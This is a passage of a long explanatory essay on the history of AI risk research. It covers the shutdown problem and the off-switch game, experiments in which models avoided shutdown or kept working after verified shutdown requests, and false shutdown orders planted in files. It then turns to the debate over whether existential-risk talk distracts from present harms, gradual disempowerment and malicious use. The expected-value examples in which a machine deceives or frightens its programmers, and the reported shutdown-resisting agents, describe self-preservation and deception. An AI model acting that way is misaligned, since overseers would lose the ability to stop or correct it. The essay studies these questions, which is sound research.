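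If shutting down is worth 2 points, honesty yields 6 points on average (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2). Deceiving the programmers into not pressing the button yields 8.3 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2), so the machine deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20 points, honesty yields 15, but frightening the programmers into pressing the button yields 18.9. The machine might do something harmful on purpose to make them press it.

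Setting both rewards at 10 removes the machine's incentive to trick people into pressing the button or into leaving it alone. But a machine that does not care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception, since a clever machine would look for ways of misleading people that the penalties did not cover. They concluded that no proposal met all five requirements and that the problem remained "wide-open".

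### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give a machine a positive incentive to keep its off switch usable. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the 2015 research agenda, also co-wrote this paper. The robot in their model has the goal of doing what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

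If the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, the robot's options have these expected values:

acting at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for a well-informed human: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the human will stop the action exactly when it is harmful. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot then treats the off switch as a source of information about its own mistakes.

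The first of the theorem's several assumptions is that the human rarely errs. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of waiting in this example falls to 6 − 10e, so the robot will stop deferring once e exceeds 40%. A more confident robot stops deferring at a lower error rate. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so the threshold is 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that disobedience is sometimes right. Their example was a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

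Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gave an example with an even lower threshold. A robot assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so the robot will book without asking if it expects more than about 1.2% of the owner's answers to be misleading. Neth pointed out that this undermines the purpose of the game, which was to keep programmers safe even if they could not specify the right goal. They now have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about people, which may be just as hard. He also noted that some reasonable decision rules, such as ones that give extra weight to the worst outcome, can lead a robot to avoid free information.

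The human also has to know enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagined an assistant that writes code to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
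|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it asks only about the newer code and runs the older code immediately, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes ignores the off switch, even though both sides want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. These results matter because the machines people most want to be able to stop are likely to know far more than their operators.

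The game's last and largest assumption is that the robot already wants what is good for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that building such a robot is itself a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had anticipated the danger with the example of an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would learn from people's reactions, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

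### Shutdown research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since defined more precisely what is impossible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every setting within a broad class. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead proposes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts changes.

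Another proposal is to train an AI to have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so that it has nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this would make the AI less useful. In his example, an agent has two moves to collect coins, but can press a button to get three more moves and collect every coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, but the indifferent agent doesn't press it half the time, however many coins it gives up.

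Thorstad also doubts that the research supports the fears behind it. An AI that resists shutdown in some situations might still obey an urgent warning that it is about to cause a catastrophe, unless it cares very little about what people want. He examines an experiment in which researchers gave 13 models maths problems and told them partway through that a script would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. A clear instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them, and the strongest wording reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the apparent resistance was probably confusion about which instruction took priority.

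Larger tests have had mixed results. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of AI agents working on programming tasks to see how seven current models would respond. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time on three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7%. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and continued working anyway. One wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" after a warning that its budget had almost run out.

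Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files the agents were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, while Fable 5 stopped for one. A real agent has to obey its operator and ignore strangers, and it may be unable to tell them apart. The off-switch game does not include this problem because it has only one human. The tests involved unfinished code rather than catastrophes, so they leave Thorstad's main objection unanswered. But even a 1% failure rate is a practical problem for a company that runs thousands of agents.

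### Categories or specialisation

Neither field's results depended on the line between existential and non-existential risk. Kleinberg and colleagues, computer scientists and an economist, illustrated their theorem with online advertising and medical tests as well as criminal justice. They needed a precise definition of fairness and a conference that would publish the proof. According to Matsui Smola and Smola, researchers who studied school and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already shown the general idea, that several definitions of fairness conflict. Specialists in algorithms might have reached it sooner if they had read more widely.

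Early work on shutdown was also connected to research on non-existential risks. Soares and three co-authors from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute presented the corrigibility paper at a workshop on "AI & Ethics", as MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced. The off-switch game uses standard tools from economics, and its example of a toddler in a self-driving car would fit in a paper on liability.

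The best argument for treating existential risk as a separate category is that people who feared a catastrophe had a reason to support research that companies had little reason to do. In 2015 no customer had a machine that resisted its off switch. The Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that funded work on risks from advanced AI, both supported the off-switch game, but so did the US National Science Foundation and a Berkeley centre for research on self-driving cars. The category probably brought the work forward by several years, although the mathematics would have been the same however the work was classified.

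Any gain to fairness research from the label "non-existential" is harder to find. Progress came from narrower fields with their own evidence and laws. The label groups COMPAS with data breaches and faulty robots, but a theorem about error rates can't be used to decide who should pay for a crash, and the right to an explanation does not make a prediction accurate.

Specialisation was enough for these gains, but it left a gap between the two problems. A mortgage program that behaved perfectly in the off-switch game would defer to the bank, even if the bank were content for it to reject black applicants, because the applicants are not players in the game. The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses both problems in one set of rules. It classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in the training data and to give a human overseer a way to stop the system.

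## Whether existential risk drew attention from present harms

Several prominent critics argued between 2015 and 2017 that concern about superintelligence distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Research on off switches in 2016 did not, however, stop anyone from proving theorems about COMPAS, the software that scores defendants. The critics combined three claims: that the danger is too speculative to work on, that concern about it uses up attention and money that present problems need, and that this concern serves powerful interests. Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, a real danger can still get too much attention, and companies can exploit a reasonable fear.

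### "Overpopulation on the planet Mars"

Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, made the best-known comparison. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) shared that February, gives his reasoning. People may colonise Mars in a few centuries, he said, and overpopulation there could become a serious problem, but nobody could do anything productive about it in 2015. He said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason, and that he worried more about jobs. He thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people.

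Ng was mainly explaining his own choice of work. When he repeated the comparison in March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to others starting committees on the subject, but did not want to be on one.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made a stronger criticism than Ng. In a 2015 article quoted in *What is more urgent for AI research* (Simeone, 2021), he called discussions of an intelligence explosion "irresponsibly distracting", given the "serious and pressing problems" of existing digital technology. Ng thought only that people who discussed superintelligence were unlikely to achieve much.

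In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, connected the complaint with discrimination. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the sexism and racism that engineers were building into software that classifies people. Baum (2016) saw two factions among AI experts and quoted her article to illustrate one of them.

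That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo published a longer argument in *Nature*, *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*. Calo had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter the year before, so he was open to some discussion of long-term risk. He and Crawford mainly objected that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI while researchers had no agreed method for studying its lasting effects on people.

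One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma puts them at high risk. The program learned from hospital records, and the hospital automatically sent asthma patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who later needed further care. An engineer who examined only the program could easily have missed the mistake, because a hospital rule caused it. Crawford and Calo also described software that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the software made the police more likely to target those people but did not reduce crime.

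Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which would study an AI system's effects on everyone involved, at every stage from conception to regulation. They noted that existing methods of ethical design usually assume that somebody will build the system, which makes them less useful for deciding whether anyone should. They wanted governments, foundations and companies to spend much more on such research.

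Crawford and Calo had better evidence that researchers were neglecting present harms than that concern about superintelligence was the reason. They open their article by stating that fears about the future are distracting researchers, but later argue that hypothetical cases have dominated *public debate*. They did not count how many researchers had changed subject or how many grants had gone elsewhere.

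Crawford and Calo's hypothetical cases also include the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. Commentators had applied it to self-driving cars, but Crawford and Calo thought it offered little guidance on larger questions, such as whether to invest in public transport instead. A car crash is not an existential risk, so they were contrasting imagined cases with systems in use, which differs from Bostrom's division between existential and other risks.

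### Whether the danger was too remote

In the same week that Crawford and Calo's article appeared, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report whose workshops they had helped to organise. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, agreed with experts in industry that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It considered the best preparation to be dealing with present risks to security, privacy and safety while also funding research on longer-term ones.

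Some policies, such as better computer security, are worth having whether or not the fears are justified. But Yampolskiy's proposal to restrict AGI research makes sense only if they are, so the NSTC's conclusion depends on leaving such measures out.

Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave a fuller argument for setting the danger aside. Most of this guide for policymakers concerns problems such as discrimination, safety and privacy, but the last part discusses three ways that what he called the AI apocalypse might happen. An AI might decide to kill everyone, an idea he found almost nowhere in computer science. It might kill everyone by accident, like the imaginary machine that destroys the Earth to make paperclips. Or people might use AI to attack humanity, which worried him more, though he thought few such attacks could become an existential threat.

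Calo doubted the paperclip story because the machine would have to be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal and advanced enough to outwit all of humanity. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains a reply to this kind of objection. A machine could understand perfectly well what people want and still pursue the flawed goal its programmers had given it. Great ability is therefore compatible with a foolish goal, though this doesn't settle whether anyone would build such a machine.

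Calo also observed that the warnings came almost entirely from people who had not worked in AI, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. He named Russell as an exception and said he had heard established computer scientists express similar fears at conferences. He accepted that even a remote chance of catastrophe might deserve some attention.

Oren Etzioni had already tried to measure what the experts thought. In March 2016 he surveyed the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an honour for senior researchers, and 80 of them replied. The survey gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it:

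| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline was "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

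Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, one of the people best known for worrying about superintelligence, had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and Etzioni had counted his answer as evidence that experts were not worried. Bostrom thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates, and his argument had never required superintelligence to be near.

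If superintelligence is 40 years away and a reliable way to control it would take 30 years to develop, researchers must start within ten years. The largest group in Etzioni's survey would still be right about the date. If the method would take only five years, researchers can wait 35 years, and Ng's comparison with Mars is reasonable. Nobody knew how long the safety research would take, and the survey did not include a question about it.

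An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom did ask about consequences. Its respondents put the chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. But most of them came from conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so they were probably more concerned about the subject than a typical AI researcher.

Ng's better argument was that nobody could do useful work on the problem so early. "The Off-Switch Game", published the year after his interview, is some evidence against this, because other researchers tested and criticised its assumptions. His timescale of hundreds of years also looks less plausible now, since by 2026 Biyani and colleagues were checking whether real AI agents obeyed shutdown requests.

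*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay on public debate about risk, defends a principle similar to the one Calo had accepted, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle justifies some attention to existential risk but does not determine how much.

### Whether attention and money were scarce

Calo thought the strongest argument against dwelling on superintelligence was opportunity cost, since time and money spent on it can't go to other problems. He borrowed the phrase "AI Policy Winter" from the information scientist Solon Barocas to describe what might follow if policymakers spent their energy on a far-fetched threat. Elsewhere in the paper, he explained that government attention is especially scarce because agencies lack technical expertise, hire slowly and compete with industry for staff. If the only person in a department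 who understands machine learning spends an afternoon on superintelligence, they can't use that time to study risk scores. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) still makes a similar argument, that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers have fewer resources.

Open Philanthropy, by contrast, decided to look into advanced AI because the stakes were potentially high and other philanthropists seemed to be paying it little attention. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year when Open Philanthropy wrote its assessment, so a new donor could make a large difference. This case requires only a plausible chance that AI will match people at most mental work within the century and a plausible chance that this will go badly, so it does not depend on Bostrom's calculation about the value of future lives. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy's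 director, Holden Karnofsky, made the subject a major priority. He estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its assessment that it did not know when such AI might arrive, and that narrower systems might change the world, and the risks, before anyone built a fully general one. It was also unsure whether the AI researchers who had signed the 2015 open letter really supported work on loss of control. It reasoned that their support would be a reason to take the danger seriously, but that a lack of support would also be a reason for concern, because the people best able to examine the danger might be neglecting it. This argument is too convenient, because the signatures are not evidence for a conclusion that Open Philanthropy would have reached either way.

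Open Philanthropy also worried that people would misuse AI. For example, governments could use machine learning to analyse surveillance data, which is also a privacy problem. One of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, suggested that AI's effects on military strategy and nuclear deterrence might be among the most serious and least studied risks. Amodei, later the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was then working at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. Open Philanthropy had not looked closely at unemployment.

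The research that Crawford and Calo wanted would also have met the test of high stakes and little funding. A foundation that applied the test to hospital software could have reached their conclusion.

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Viktoriya Krakovna considered the competition for media attention, funding and talent separately. As a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, she had a stake in the answer, but she conceded that most articles on advanced AI were alarmist. She said she would be happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence altogether and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead.

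She denied that the two kinds of work competed for money. Donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy cared about advanced AI in particular and would probably not have funded safety research that applied only to current systems. She described the funding as "two growing pies" that overlapped very little. She also thought that few researchers had left other subjects for advanced AI safety. People who cared most about social justice would tend to study biased algorithms anyway, while those who cared most about the distant future would study superintelligence. This is plausible, but she gave no figures for funding or researchers.

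The Future of Life Institute's first grants provide partial evidence on this question. In July 2015 the Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, most of it from Musk's $10 million and some from Open Philanthropy. The largest grant, $1.5 million, funded a centre for AI policy research under Bostrom, and MIRI received money to study how to align superintelligent systems with human values. But the Institute also funded projects on the economic effects of AI, systems that can explain their decisions, and human control of weapons, the kind of shorter-term work that Larks complained about. Money raised through fear of superintelligence thus supported some work on present problems, as Krakovna wrote. But none of the examples in the Institute's announcement concerned racial or sexual discrimination, Crawford's main subject.

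The grants show only part of what a funder would need to know:

change in funding for present harms = new money spent on them − old money moved away from them

If, for example, $1 million of the $7 million went to work on present harms, the fear of superintelligence reduced total funding for that work only if it led other funders to withdraw more than $1 million. Krakovna's argument about donors' motives suggests that they did not, but it applies less well to public money. The US National Science Foundation helped pay for the off-switch game and could have spent the same money on fairness.

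### Who gains from the fear

Crawford's *New York Times* article also suggested why superintelligence received so much attention. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator". But for people who already faced bias, she added, "the threats are here".

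Later critics put more emphasis on companies. In an opinion piece for *Undark*, Calo wrote that talk of an existential threat gives more standing to those who work most closely with AI and supports the lenient rules they would prefer. Companies could plausibly benefit from such talk because a rule about machines that do not yet exist costs them little, whereas an audit for racial bias costs money now and may force them to withdraw a product. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the criticism to rich countries, connecting their fear of extinction with investment that harms people in poorer ones.

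Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the distraction argument as a series of premises. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies direct discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to direct legislation there too. For each supposed effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

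They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the release of ChatGPT more simply explained both the investment and the fear. Executives had also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing down dangers. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased images in 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline, so the company was not talking only about the future.

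These examples weaken the argument, although Swoboda and colleagues chose them to answer particular claims and did not measure how companies behave in general. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has promoted concern about existential risk since 2014.

The argument from interests can also be applied to the people who make it. Ng worked for Baidu when he dismissed the danger, and Yann LeCun worked for Facebook when he made the remark, which Calo quotes, that computers do not have testosterone. A company that sells AI may benefit if people believe its products are extremely powerful, but it may also benefit if they believe the products are harmless. If someone gains from a warning, that is a reason to check the evidence for it, but it does not show how large the danger is.

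### The headline experiments

If talk of existential risk distracts the public, people who have just read about human extinction should worry less about bias or misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

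Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

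The headlines about extinction did affect people. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of *immediate* harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
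| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and could expect three or four to pass this threshold by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

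If existential risk distracted people from present harms, the table would show a fall, but six of the seven changes are rises. The exception is a 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment, which is fairly good evidence against a strong effect. However, the third experiment was not an exact repeat. Participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and reading a long list of present harms may itself have reminded people to worry about them.

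In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Surprisingly, they rated the two about equally for impact. By Bostrom's test, human extinction is far worse than misinformation, so participants were probably not using the scale to compare numbers of deaths or lost generations. They may have given any serious harm a high score. If so, a scale that ends at ten could also hide some changes in how seriously they took each kind of harm.

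The online essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* presented the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Later research on messaging suggests that campaigners who fear extinction may raise more public concern by talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Public concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers, who came from organisations such as the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State, were studying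 how to persuade people and did not test whether concern about one danger displaces concern about another.

### Funding, careers and legislators' time

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate every danger higher, but a legislative committee with ten hours for hearings on AI has less time for other topics if it spends more on extinction. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, whereas a foundation's staff may spend years among colleagues who share a particular worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites an opposing argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

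Evidence about governments is mixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues add that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits do. This is a fair defence of one summit, but it holds only if those other bodies do deal with bias and misinformation. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers.

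President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Swoboda and colleagues cite his decisions as evidence that politicians had kept their attention on present harms. The decisions show where Newsom stood, but the legislature had already spent time debating and passing the bill he vetoed, and nobody knows how it would otherwise have used that time.

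Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown during the same period. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about extinction, it gave the group about $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. A severe loss of funding therefore looks unlikely, at least in the short term. But ChatGPT had made every aspect of AI more prominent, and funding for present harms might have grown even faster if fewer people had worried about extinction.

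The effect on research careers is the hardest to assess. In 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that students at elite universities such as Stanford had become fixated on an AI apocalypse. Some of them might otherwise have studied algorithmic fairness, but others might have gone into finance or never worked on AI. A survey could ask young researchers which other subjects they had considered, though people are often poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

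## Risks that fitted neither category, and later classifications

Some dangers fit neither side of the argument over distraction, which treated existential risks and present harms as rivals and so assumed that every danger was one or the other. A harm that looks minor today may contribute to a collapse decades later, and one fault in a training method can produce both an annoying chatbot and a machine that tries to seize power. From 2018 onwards, several writers described such cases, and others proposed new ways to classify the risks of AI.

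### Small harms that add up

Bostrom's test depends on how bad an outcome is, regardless of how quickly it arrives. But most of the AI examples in the literature were sudden, and the philosopher Toby Ord described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, called this the "decisive" view and contrasted it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the systems society depends on, until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

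Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, based the argument on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance begins in one place, such as an error in a trading program. It spreads through connections to other parts of the system and grows as other programs build on the faulty output. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

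She gives no figures, but a small calculation shows why people could miss the build-up. Suppose a country can survive a huge cyberattack as long as at least one of three things holds up: its backup power, its banks or public trust in official announcements. If each has a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

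If years of smaller harms raise each chance to 50%, the result is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 1 in 8

Each harm made one failure ten times as likely, but together they made the collapse a thousand times as likely. A regulator who assessed the harms one at a time would not notice the combined effect.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. People no longer trust their governments or each other, so countries cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario includes loss of privacy, inequality and manipulation, all of which Meek and colleagues'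 2016 table listed as non-existential.

One objection is that humanity has recovered from earlier collapses of civilisation. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse could spread, but not that it would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. Permanence is essential to Bostrom's definition, and the scenario gives no reason why the survivors could not rebuild.

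Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to an earlier step. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, feedback only makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise against it and change course. The objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who describes citizens resisting surveillance, although in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely.

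Jedlička's criticism makes any one path to collapse less likely, but it adds others, including some that begin with people's expectations. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of a powerful machine could cause a major social conflict before anyone has built one.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument that does not depend on a cyberattack or a collapse. The argument also appears in a version for a machine learning conference, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

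The argument starts from the observation that large institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, and a culture that makes its members unproductive tends to die out. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it, and the need for people declines. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep representing its citizens. It can also use AI to influence what they believe, which makes it harder for them to organise.

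Losses in one area cause losses in others, since people without an income have less political influence, and without that influence they cannot protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result would be global and permanent, and therefore an existential catastrophe, even if no machine had rebelled. They also conclude that nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough.

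An online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the economic step. People might stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and other assets. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to human owners, and governments can tax it. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and agree among themselves to prevent it. The likely result would be extreme power for a few people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. The essay makes an exception for misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Its author guesses that, without misalignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power.

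Defenders of the paper replied in a comment thread, *Also very rough response*, that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. They added that people can keep formal power but lose real control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter replied that kings did not give up their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this, so the comparison fits a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

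The two sides also disagree about how much it helps that the danger is slow. According to the essay, people can study a slow danger and respond as it develops. This is true of most slow dangers, but in this case people would be losing their means of response, such as votes, strikes and money.

The dispute matters less for classification than it seems to, because Bostrom's definition can also cover a small group that permanently imposes its values on the world. Both outcomes might therefore be existential catastrophes that begin with people losing their jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one such path as a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI removes people from paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities, but the flowchart does not show that governments would allow this.

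*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. A team that works faster may win business even if its decisions no longer reflect what its human members value. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

### Accidents and attacks

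Classifying risks by severity does not distinguish mistakes from attacks. Sotala and Yampolskiy had left deliberate harm out of their survey, and Amodei and colleagues had treated it as a related but separate problem. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published a report devoted to it, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

One of their examples is spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written for a particular victim. Before AI, criminals had to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and a convincing one to a few, because researching each victim takes time. A program that does the research and writing lets them send convincing messages to many people. Other examples include programs that search for security flaws, drones adapted to carry weapons, and governments that use AI to profile their citizens. AI can also let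 attackers act from further away and make them harder to identify.

Avin, a researcher at CSER, used the distinction in lecture slides a few days later. Avin (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, drew a grid with accidents in one column and malicious use in the other, and put one or two works in every cell except one. Besides works already mentioned, it includes *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of simple simulated tests for safe behaviour:

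| | Accident | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Near term | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; *AI Safety Gridworlds* | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* |
| Long term | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | :( |

The last cell of Avin's table contains only a sad face, but a later slide lists topics for it: arms races, the distribution of power, the prediction of human behaviour and ubiquitous surveillance. Hibbard had also described how a small group might rule humanity with an army of robots. But the field had no standard work on these risks comparable to *Superintelligence*.

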